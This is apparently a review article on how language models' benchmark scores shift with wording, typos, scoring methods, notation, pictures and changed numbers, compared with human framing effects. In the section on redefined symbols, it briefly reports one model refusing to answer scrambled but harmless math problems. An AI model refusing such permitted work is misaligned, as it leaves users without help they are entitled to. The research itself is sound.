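Programming scores fell almost to zero. On HumanEval, which asks a model to complete short programs, damaged words cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. A human programmer would probably have repaired such obvious damage. But a space inside a variable name changes the code itself, so these results are weak evidence about sensitivity to presentation.

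Romanou and colleagues also ranked their six open models on each test before and after a single change, and the ranking differed in 63% of cases. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places when either score moves by a point, so a different ranking doesn't always mean a large change in scores. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the rankings most, while spaces around punctuation barely affected them.

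### Splitting the variation between question and wording

An average drop conceals changes that cancel, which the brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues can detect. To calculate it, mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of presentations of question i in which the model was right. The total variance of the marks is then the sum of two parts:

- the variance of pᵢ from question to question, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard
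- the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is large when the model is often right in some presentations of a question and wrong in others

Suppose a model answers three questions, each presented four ways, and is right four times on the first, twice on the second and never on the third. The shares it gets right, pᵢ, are 1, 0.5 and 0. The variance between questions is 0.167, and the variance within questions, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), is 0.083. The brittleness score is the within-question share of the 0.25 total, which is one third.

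About half the variance lay within questions for most open models in the study, and a little over a quarter for the two commercial models. Two randomly chosen presentations of a question receive different marks less often than that. A model with 65% accuracy has a total variance of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If half of that lies within questions, the two marks will differ about 23% of the time. For a model with 77% accuracy and a quarter of its variance within questions, the figure is about 9%.

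Even these figures are upper bounds. Each prompt was run only once, so they include variation between runs of an identical prompt, which the full calculation separates from the effect of presentation. This can inflate the figures greatly. If the model in the earlier example, which has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, were run once on each of many presentations, nearly all the variance would lie within questions. Its brittleness score would be close to 100%, even though wording has no effect on its chance of answering correctly.

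Guessing may also affect the comparison between tests. On both MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, more than half the variance was between versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in how robust they are to changes in form. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA, a model that does not know the answer and picks a different option each time would produce the same pattern.

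### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues asked whether words or grammar matter more. They had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite each question in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, while the other kept the words but changed the structure of the main clause, for instance from active to passive. Before changing the structure, they used a grammar-checking program to confirm that the sentence allowed it.

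On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The difference between the two effects was smaller on the other two tests. On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, the average losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points on a word-overlap score. On AMEGA, where models write free answers about clinical cases, the average losses were 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50, and for most models neither change had a statistically significant effect. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

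Another possible explanation is that the rewriting made some questions harder by replacing technical terms. In the paper's own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The rewriting model changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit", although it had been instructed to keep technical terms. A psychology student who knew the theory by name might hesitate over the new version. The methods section describes no human check of the rewritten questions.

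The pattern of losses is also consistent with some of the questions having been damaged. Every model that scored above 60% on the original MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whichever company had built it, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Damage to a fixed share of the questions would lower the scores of all capable models by similar amounts. But the losses could also be similar because the models all rely on familiar terms, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

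A comparison with Romanou and colleagues is more informative because both groups tested Llama 3.3 70B. Synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 9.3 points in one study. In the other, paraphrases that changed the vocabulary lowered its score by an average of 0.8 points across six tests, including MMLU. The sets of tests differ, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap. GPT-4o paraphrased the question in the study with the smaller drop, whereas the rewriting in the other study also changed the answer options and replaced terms such as "Hierarchy of needs". Much of the 7.7-point average drop therefore probably reflects how the researchers generated synonyms.

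Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more on MMLU, and conclude that size does not bring robustness. This is partly because a model that scores 26% on a four-option test is barely better than chance, so its score has little room to fall. As a share of its margin over random guessing, Qwen 3 4B lost about 24% (9.7 of 41 points), while the 235-billion-parameter version lost about 16% (9.4 of 60.5). On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less even in absolute terms. Faghih and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen 3 changed their answers less often.

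### When the scoring creates the flip

The most direct challenge to this literature comes from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the reported sensitivity to two common methods of scoring answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they tested seven models, including ones from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. A template is the fixed text around a question, such as the instructions and the line that asks for an answer.

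Rigid answer matching compares the reply with an answer key, character by character or by a fixed pattern. Suppose the key to the invoice question is "150". A template that ends "Reply with a number only" gets the reply "150", which is marked right. A politer template gets "The total is 1,000, so 15% comes to one hundred and fifty", which is marked wrong. The researcher records a change from right to wrong, although the model gave the same answer both times.

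In likelihood scoring, the researcher looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as its answer. The model never writes a reply. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives "A" a probability of 40% and "B" 35%. After "Think about it and answer:", it would probably begin with an ordinary word such as "The", so the letters might get 0.2% and 0.4%. The method would record a change from A to B, but such small probabilities are weak evidence of which letter the model would name at the end of a reply. It could still be A.

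When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply was correct, scores varied much less between prompt templates, and the models' ranking became more consistent. They conclude that the sensitivity may come more from the evaluation method than from the models.

The other studies support part of this conclusion. Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers in three ways. Averaged over their 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 when partial overlap of words earned credit, and 1.8 when a program scored similarity of meaning. Switching from the first method to the third therefore more than halved the apparent effect. However, more lenient scoring can hide real differences as well as false ones, so the smallest drop is not necessarily the most accurate.

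Romanou and colleagues required models to put the chosen letter between special markers, and a program read only the text between them. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33% to under 11%. Most of these tests offer four or five options, so random guessing would score around 20% or more. A score so far below chance suggests that many replies had no readable letter in the required place. That is a fault if another program has to read the reply, though a person might easily find the right answer in it.

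The scoring set-up can change a model's result more than rewording does. Romanou and colleagues report 65% for Qwen 3 32B on the unaltered GSM8K, while Faghih and colleagues report 94% for Qwen 3 32B on a large sample of the same problems. Neither figure involves rewording, so the 29-point gap must come from the set-up, most likely from how each group asked for answers and extracted them. The gap casts doubt on the 45-point loss that Romanou and colleagues report from padding on this test, because padding may have made an already unreliable extraction fail more often.

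The challenge has limits. Templates leave the question unchanged, so a result about templates does not show that models answer a reworded question the same way. Faghih and colleagues also avoided both of the criticised methods. They let the models write freely, treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number, and accepted a mark on a factual answer only if at least three of four AI judges agreed. AI judges make mistakes too, but formatting quirks are much less likely to mislead them.

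### Paraphrases that ask something else

Rewording a question can also accidentally change its meaning. The model may then answer the new question correctly but be marked wrong because the researcher still uses the original answer key, which makes the model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

The stricter check by Faghih and colleagues lets us estimate how often this happens. They first had GPT-4.1-mini approve the paraphrases, then repeated the GSM8K analysis with only those that GPT-5 also approved. The share of problems whose mark changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o. Removing the doubtful paraphrases therefore eliminated between a quarter and a half of the apparent changes in these stronger models. The numbers are small, since 1% of this test is about ten problems, but the share fell for all three models.

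Weaker models showed no such improvement. The share stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5 and rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%, for the smallest Qwen model. Drift adds a roughly constant number of false flips, which make up more of the total when a model seldom errs. Studies of rewording will therefore need cleaner paraphrases as models improve.

Drift is less of a concern for typos. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or merged or split words. It found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example because the phrase "greater than" was garbled. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

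### Chance and rerun baselines

The same prompt can also get different answers by chance, even at a temperature of zero, because of small rounding differences. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a machine keeps only whole numbers, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1 and makes the total 101. The Thinking Machines post traces much of the problem to online services processing many users' requests together, because the number of requests in a group can change the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may then differ.

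Running the same wording twice gives a baseline for how often answers change without rewording. Suppose two runs of the same wording give different answers to 6% of the questions, and two runs of different wordings give different answers to 10%. Rewording then accounts for about four percentage points, and the other six would have occurred without it.

In the product-recommendation study described earlier, rewording the prompt changed the recommendations more than rerunning the same prompt did. This is the clearest evidence here that wording has an effect beyond chance, but when someone asks for advice, a different phrasing may give the system a fair reason to recommend something else.

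The accuracy studies did not rerun identical prompts to measure how much results vary by chance, but chance affects some of their results more than others. A rerun turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, so over thousands of questions it leaves average accuracy nearly unchanged. Chance therefore cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos. It could explain part of the 3.1% of GSM8K problems on which GPT-4.1's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, since the model's average hardly moved by that measure. Faghih and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 through an online service, which gave them less control over the computation than they had with the many open models they ran on their own machines.

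### What survives the challenge

The largest recent figures come from very small models, from text in which half the words may be misspelt, from synonyms that replaced technical terms, or from scoring that treats a misplaced letter as a wrong answer. They therefore don't show how leading models respond to ordinary rewording. With cleaner paraphrases of school mathematics problems, the share of GPT-4.1's marks that changed fell to about 2%, and some of that may be chance.

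Some sensitivity remains after every correction that the data allow. Small models' marks still changed on more than a tenth of the GSM8K problems after the stricter check, with free answers and normalised numbers. Damaged text lowers the accuracy of strong models too. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues pooled only the questions for which they could extract an answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2% under the three most damaging changes to the text. Unreadable replies and chance cannot explain that drop, and lost information can explain little of it.

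The remaining changes are unevenly spread. GPT-4.1's marks changed on 3% of the school problems but on 14% of the SimpleQA questions, where it often did not know the answer. Of the TruthfulQA questions it answered correctly in the original wording, 23% received conflicting marks across the paraphrases, compared with 54% of those it got wrong or declined. Part of that difference arises because, on questions it didn't answer correctly, the mark could also change when the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining.

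*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2025) varied the instructions, worked examples and warnings against prejudice in tests of social bias. Ambiguous questions were a common factor in sensitivity to the prompt across advanced models. These questions don't give the model enough information to settle on one answer, so a small change in the instructions can change its answer.

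## Do AI systems treat the same mathematics alike in different notation?

It is easiest to test whether an answer depends on how a formula is written in mathematics, where people rarely dispute the right answer. Researchers have tried changes ranging from showing the same text as a picture to using new numbers. One small problem can illustrate them all. Tickets cost 4 pounds each, and each order has a 6-pound fee. How many tickets, x, can Ana order with 30 pounds? The equation is 4x + 6 = 30, so x is 6.

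| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | The same text as a picture or in handwriting | 6 |
| Name of the unknown | 4 × pianoRiver + 6 = 30 | 6 |
| Symbol | 4x ♠ 6 = 30, where ♠ means plus | 6 |
| Story | Books 4 cm thick and a 6 cm bookend on a 30 cm shelf | 6 |
| Numbers | Ana has 41 pounds | 8 |

The first four changes do not affect the calculation, but the fifth makes it harder, because 35 divided by 4 is 8.75 and the solver has to recognize that Ana can buy only whole tickets.

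### Typed text, pictures and handwriting

Most chatbots that accept pictures process them differently from typed text, using a component called a vision encoder to convert them into a form the language model can use. The system can therefore get a photographed equation wrong either by misreading it, such as by taking a 6 for an 8, or by reading it correctly and then reasoning badly.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) separated these causes by giving models each problem as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as the model's own transcription of the picture. If misreading were to blame, models would score as badly on the transcription as on the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with seven models. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, from Lau and colleagues for MATH-500 and from Sun and colleagues for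 GSM8K.

| Model and test | Typed text | Own transcription | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MATH-500 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MATH-500 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.8 | 30.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 78.0 | 87.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.2, GSM8K | 95.8 | 68.2 | 96.5 |

In the first four rows, the models score at least as well with the transcription as with the typed text, so they can read the pictures. They do worse only when they must solve the problem directly from the picture. Chance does not explain the MATH-500 losses, since Lau and colleagues ran everything three times and the scores varied by only about a point between runs. A model might still read less carefully when solving a problem than when copying it out, and this design would not detect that.

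In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B gave wrong answers to 144 problems shown as pictures, and it had transcribed 133 of them (92%) correctly. That percentage is less informative than it looks, because the model also got about 122 of the 500 problems wrong as typed text. Most of the 133 were probably too hard for it in either form.

Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and concluded that pictures make models less likely to show their working. Replies to pictures were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped steps. Calculation and formatting errors became more common, but conceptual and reasoning errors did not. Shorter working may explain why Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on school problems in their study but under 5 on harder problems in the other study, where each prompt included an instruction to reason. Lau and colleagues report that reply length does not account for the gap they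 found.

The position of the instructions can matter more than whether a problem is presented as text or as a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% of the GSM8K problems when the picture contained both the instructions and the problem, but only 4% when the instructions were typed beside the picture. The model could read the problems and do the arithmetic in the first case, so the drop must come from how it responded to the set-up.

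GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern from the smaller models. It answered equally well from pictures and from text, but scored 28 points lower when it worked from its own transcription. Since it could evidently read the pictures, it probably made mistakes when copying them, such as leaving out part of the problem.

Other strong models still lose a little accuracy. In tests by Lau and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 95.9% to 93.8% on MATH-500 and from 82.0% to 77.8% on GPQA. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 fell from 79.9% to 73.9% on mathematics problems, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.2% to 58.8%. The paper calls the gap more pronounced in the smaller model, but it is slightly narrower in percentage points.

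Sun and colleagues tested handwriting by using a font that imitates it. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most. Fixed-width lettering and inverted colours had little effect. Misreading is a more plausible cause here than with print, and one misread sign can change the answer. A transcription that turns 4x + 6 into 4x − 6 gets only one character wrong, but it makes x equal 9. A font is an imperfect substitute for a person's writing because it draws every 4 the same way, whereas a hurried 4 may look like a 9.

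### New names for the unknowns

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, covering 1938 to 2024. They had OpenAI's o3 rename the variables in four ways. In the ticket problem, x might become a descriptive name (ticketCount), a string of unrelated words (pianoRiver), a misleading mathematical term (primeDivisor) or random characters (q7Zk2v). A fifth version changed the numbers. They tested 18 models, and these are the scores of three, in per cent:

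| Version | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 |
| Descriptive name | 52.8 | 75.2 | 23.0 |
| Unrelated words | 47.6 | 74.3 | 22.2 |
| Misleading term | 49.5 | 72.8 | 21.7 |
| Random characters | 46.8 | 72.9 | 21.4 |
| New numbers | 38.6 | 63.5 | 13.8 |

According to the paper's summary, renaming lowers o3's score by 4.7 points, but this is the worst of the four results, and the average loss is 2.3 points. In a test on matched pairs of problems, chance was an unlikely explanation for o3's losses with unrelated words and random characters, but it could not be ruled out for the misleading terms. Descriptive names did not significantly change the scores of most of the 18 models.

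About three quarters of the problems ask for a proof, and an AI grader marked the proofs. The grader also had to follow arguments containing symbols such as q7Zk2v, so grading errors could account for some of the drop in scores. Hao and colleagues' results on ALG514, a set of school algebra problems, provide a useful check because short answers are much easier to grade than proofs. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.3% with random characters, as 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance.

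Renaming a variable doesn't change the mathematics, but some of the new names make a problem harder. A solver has to copy a random string exactly, perhaps dozens of times, and may wrongly assume that a real number called primeDivisor is prime. The descriptive names are the fairest test of whether a model can ignore a change of name, and they hurt performance the least.

Edits designed to cause failures can lower accuracy much more. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 20% on one competition problem after experts edited the problem without changing its answer. The experts exploited their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, so the drop is the effect of a deliberate attack on a single problem.

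### New symbols for old operations

Replacing an operator is a purer test than renaming a variable, since mathematicians expect variable names to change but rarely see a new sign for "plus". In *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) replaced the arrow that means "if … then" in logic with a spade and asked five models to prove two standard theorems. One is that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. The prompt listed the axioms and the rule of inference in the spade notation, which is all a formal proof requires.

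Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, did best. When the prompt contained only the axioms it needed, it got 87% of the required steps right with the arrow and 72% with the spade. When the prompt listed all 14 axioms, the model got 67% right with the arrow and 33% with the spade. The paper highlights a fall from 87% to 33%, which combines the change of symbol with the change in the list of axioms.

These numbers are very uncertain. Each is based on two theorems with three attempts at each, and the researcher who marked the proofs could see which symbol the prompt used. Three of the five models got 10% or less of the steps right even with the arrow, so their scores could hardly drop.

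One result, however, favored the unfamiliar symbol. With all 14 axioms in the prompt, GPT-3.5 kept to the supplied rules and assumptions in three of six attempts with the arrow and in all six with the spade. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar symbol made the model less likely to use material memorized in training. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence at best.

Newer models appear to cope better with redefined terms. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. Some of the transformations replaced words and supplied a definition, such as letting "most" mean "least". All eight models handled these relatively well.

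Most of the other transformations were closer to puzzles than to new notation. One reversed the letters of every word, so that "How many tickets" became "woH ynam stekcit". Others wrote the text in a zigzag or interleaved it with a second problem. The prompt explained how to recover the original text. On average across all 13 transformations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some open models lost about half their accuracy.

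Golikov and colleagues regard the text transformations as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but the solver still has to decode the text before doing the mathematics, so a wrong answer may come from the decoding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when alternate lines ran backwards, but 65% when the text ran up and down in columns. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

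### A new story around the same sum

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 school competition problems, each rewritten four times with a new story and new variable names but the same numbers. The rewrites imitated how teachers often reuse a problem by changing its setting. The largest drop in accuracy was 11.5 points, for a small mathematical model from Nvidia. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, the two Claude models tested each fell 3.3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose 0.2 points.

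The paper gives no margins of error. Each problem in the original set is worth 0.77 points, so GPT-5's loss equals one problem. The losses of the Claude models amount to about four problems.

An example in the paper also shows how easily a new story can change the mathematics. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x more dogs or x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The answer is x = 5. In the new version, Alice owns 16 first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same whether Alice acquired 4y more first editions or Bob gave her y signed copies.

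A signed copy does not become a first edition by being given away, so on a literal reading Alice still has 16 first editions after Bob's gift, and y is 8. The answer in the key is 5, so a model that read the new story carefully would get no credit.

This may have affected the design of the whole study. Kirtane and colleagues chose this type of rewriting after a pilot on one problem, partly because it was the type on which the best models did worst. GPT-4o's success rate, measured over five runs, fell from 100% to 20%. The paper's appendix suggests that the pilot used the dog-walking problem. If so, the models may have done badly because the rewrite changed the problem. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand, but the stronger models' scores fell so little that a few such errors could account for the drop.

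### New numbers, same method

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, made this kind of test well known. It turns problems from GSM8K into templates and fills in new names and numbers. According to Kutakh's *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that performance differed by up to 15% from the original problems, and fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. They took this as a sign that language models match patterns rather than reason.

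Figures of this kind need careful statistics because scores also vary by chance. If the model in the earlier example, which had an 80% chance of solving any problem, took two tests of 100 different problems each, its scores would differ by more than 11 points about one time in twenty. Researchers who test many models and quote the largest fall will tend to overstate the typical one. When Kirtane and colleagues compared 21 open models on GSM-Symbolic and ordinary school problems, the results ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 3.0.

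Kutakh gave 1,000 matched pairs from GSM-Symbolic to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the original problems to 96.6% on the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time if the pairs were independent, but many share an original problem, so the evidence is weaker. Accuracy still fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points when the model wrote a program to do the calculation.

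Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University, found much larger falls. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* tested six models on new versions of GSM8K and MATH problems. When the models explained their reasoning in words, GPT-OSS-120B's score on GSM8K fell from 97.3% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's from 97.0% to 73.8%. The researchers also had the models write their method as a program, which a computer then ran. This removes slips in arithmetic, and a model that grasps the method should write essentially the same program whatever the numbers. With programs, the two models' scores fell by less, but still by 14.5 and 19.8 points.

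Faults in the test explain part of this gap. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the new GSM8K problems and 17% of the new MATH problems, so a model that solved every new GSM8K problem would score about 92%. They say that removing the faulty problems changes the gap only modestly. They also limited reasoning models' replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions before the answer.

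Rounding matters even more for the two models for which the paper lets us check its effect directly. As with Ana's 41 pounds, new numbers can produce a fraction where the original gave a whole number. After extra training on programs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2% on the originals and 74.6% on the new versions. When the researchers rounded the answers automatically, the score on the new versions rose to 83.1%, so more than half of the gap came from rounding. The share was larger for Mistral 7B, another small open model. Rounding raised its score on the new versions from 53.7% to 59.8%, compared with 60.9% on the originals. Knowing when to round is part of solving the problem, but the original problems didn't require it.

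The extra training also made the two models' mistakes more consistent. The number of problems that Llama got wrong in the original and in every new version rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training produced consistency without correctness, but their table shows that Llama's accuracy rose by about five points on both the original problems and the new versions.

Changing the numbers also lowered scores the most on the Putnam problems, by 12.9 points for o3 (the paper's discussion section gives 10.3). AI judges checked the new versions, and people then audited a tenth of them, about 105 problems, and found no substantive errors. The true share of faulty problems is therefore probably below 3%, too low to explain the drop.

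Harder mathematics is a more likely explanation. Hao and colleagues designed the new versions to keep the original solution steps, but Zhou and colleagues left out competition problems of this kind because their solutions often depend on special relationships among the given numbers. Problem setters pick constants that cancel neatly, and the replacement constants may not. So, as with the altered invoice earlier, a lower score on the new version does not show that a model is reacting to notation alone.

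### Did the models remember the originals?

Language models learn from huge collections of text that may include published test problems and their solutions. A model that remembers a solution can solve the original without being able to solve a variant. Hao and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the losses on the Putnam problems, but their experiment does not test this separately.

Some results are hard to explain mainly by recall. Descriptive names change the text of a Putnam problem just as random characters do, but they lower scores much less. A model could still recognise a lightly edited problem, so this is evidence only against word-for-word recall. GSM8K has been public since 2021, yet Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by just over one point when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. On those problems, at least, remembering the originals cannot have raised its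 score by much.

The results on the new stories are also weak evidence that memory of well-known tests is not the main cause. Half of the originals came from MATH, a widely used public test, and half from other past competitions. Claude Opus lost 0.4 points on the MATH problems and 6.1 on the others, where its score was already much lower. If memory were the main cause, the larger loss should have been on MATH. However, the other problems were also on the public web, and 6 points is only about four of the 65 originals.

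Testing models on unpublished problems would settle whether memory explains the difference. If a model did worse on a new problem when the symbols were renamed, memory could not be the reason.

### Do stronger models lose less?

The strongest models usually lose the least when problems are presented as pictures or with new stories. Lau and colleagues found that four small models lost an average of 7.2 points on MATH-500, while three stronger ones lost 2.5. The stronger models had little room to gain or lose points on that test, and they lost 7.5 points on the harder GPQA.

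On the Putnam problems, the answer depends on how one measures the loss. Random characters lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 5.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 5.1, which is 7% of the problems Gemini had solved and 19% of those Claude had solved. New numbers lowered the scores by 19% and 48% on the same measure. Neither measure is entirely fair, because a weak model has few points to lose, but more of the problems it does solve are probably near the limit of its ability, where a small disturbance matters most.

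Models trained to reason at length can still lose accuracy when a problem is presented differently. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the three reasoning models lost 23 to 25 points on GSM8K when they reasoned in words, compared with 17 to 19 for the other three. The limit on reply length may have affected this comparison, since long reasoning is more likely to reach it. When problems were given new stories, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-30B also lost 5.1 points, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary version.

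## Are AI systems swayed by presentation more than people are?

People also change their answers when only the presentation changes. Psychologists and pollsters have measured this since at least 1941, and some of the effects they found are larger than most of those recently reported for AI systems.

### Spacing and the order of operations

Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, showed undergraduates equations and asked whether the two sides must be equal whatever the letters stand for. One of them looked like this:

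w+n × r+k = r+k × w+n

Multiplication comes before addition, so the left side is w + (n × r) + k and the right side is r + (k × w) + n. If w, n, r and k are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side equals 11 and the right side equals 9, so the equation is invalid. But the narrow gaps around the plus signs make w+n and r+k look like units. A reader who adds first gets (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) on the left and (3 + 4) × (1 + 2) on the right. Both equal 21, so that reader will call the equation valid.

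Each participant judged 240 equations. Some had narrow gaps around the additions, some had them around the multiplications, and the rest had even spacing. Adding before multiplying led to the wrong verdict on half of the equations and did not change the verdict on the other half.

Where the order of operations mattered, people's accuracy was 38.7 points lower when the spacing grouped the additions than when it grouped the multiplications. The difference was only 2 points where the order did not matter, so the spacing changed which operation people did first rather than making the equations harder to read in general.

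Participants got 93.7% of the order-sensitive equations right with helpful spacing, but only about 55% with misleading spacing. Adding first gives the wrong verdict on every equation of this kind, so they must have added first on more than 40% of the equations with misleading spacing. They knew the rule, because the instructions reminded them of it and they saw a tick or a cross after every answer. The spacing affected nearly everyone. Of the 44 participants in the analysis, 43 did better when it was helpful.

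The conditions did encourage mistakes. The wide gaps were about eight times as wide as the narrow ones, and participants were told to work quickly and typically took about 2.3 seconds to answer correctly. Spacing is also usually a good guide, since people and typesetting programs both tend to leave less room around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign.

In a companion study, *The Alignment of Ordering and Space in Arithmetic Computation* (2007), Landy and Goldstone had students work out sums such as "2+3 × 4". The right answer is 14, but someone who follows the spacing and adds first will get 20. The students made more mistakes of this kind when the spacing was misleading. When numbers stood close together, the students were also more likely to multiply where they should have added, which in this sum would give 24. Even so, only about 9% of their answers were wrong, and in a second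 experiment with some larger numbers, spacing had only a slight effect on overall accuracy.

### Framing and survey questions

The best-known case of people reacting to wording is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked two groups of students to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Sher and McKenzie later adapted the problem.

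| | First group (152 people) | Second group (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 400 people will die: 22% chose it |
| Gamble | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

Both groups faced the same options, yet support for the certain one differed by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. However, the disease problem does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because either option is defensible and people may take the wording as a hint about what the speaker thinks.

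Another of their experiments does. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the other two options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman gave another 86 people the same two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one. People can evidently recognise the better choice once the options are added up, but they often don't add them up themselves.

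Pollsters found similar effects in opinion surveys. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported asking half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's CBS News article *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow such speeches but only 54% would forbid them. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Another is that people without a firm opinion tend to answer no to either question.

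Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that Rugg's effect reappeared in 36 repetitions across ten countries. Their own study retested a subtler change, asking whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed the freedom to speak" instead of "allowed to speak". In 1974, the extra words had raised approval in the United States from 65.8% to 71.7%. When Silber and colleagues put the question to 23,370 people in 11 countries, the effect appeared in the United States and four others but not in the remaining six. They attribute the difference to how much each country values freedom.

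The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the country should admit communist reporters, but 73% did when they had first answered a question about American reporters in communist countries. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people rated Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. Gore's rating fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second.

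Surveys do not typically show effects this large. Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception. In 1989, for example, 34% of Americans said they would forbid a speech by an admitted communist, and 35% said they would not allow one.

### Handwriting and expert disagreement

Handwriting can affect a mark even when the examiner can read every word. No More Marking, a company that runs school assessments, quotes an examiner from a 2018 study by Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, as saying of one script, "Scruffy writing, can't be bothered writing too much". In the company's own trial, AI systems and teachers judged which of two scripts was better, and the company blames many of the biggest disagreements on teachers' bias against bad handwriting. One teacher reviewed her decision and agreed that the handwriting had misled her.

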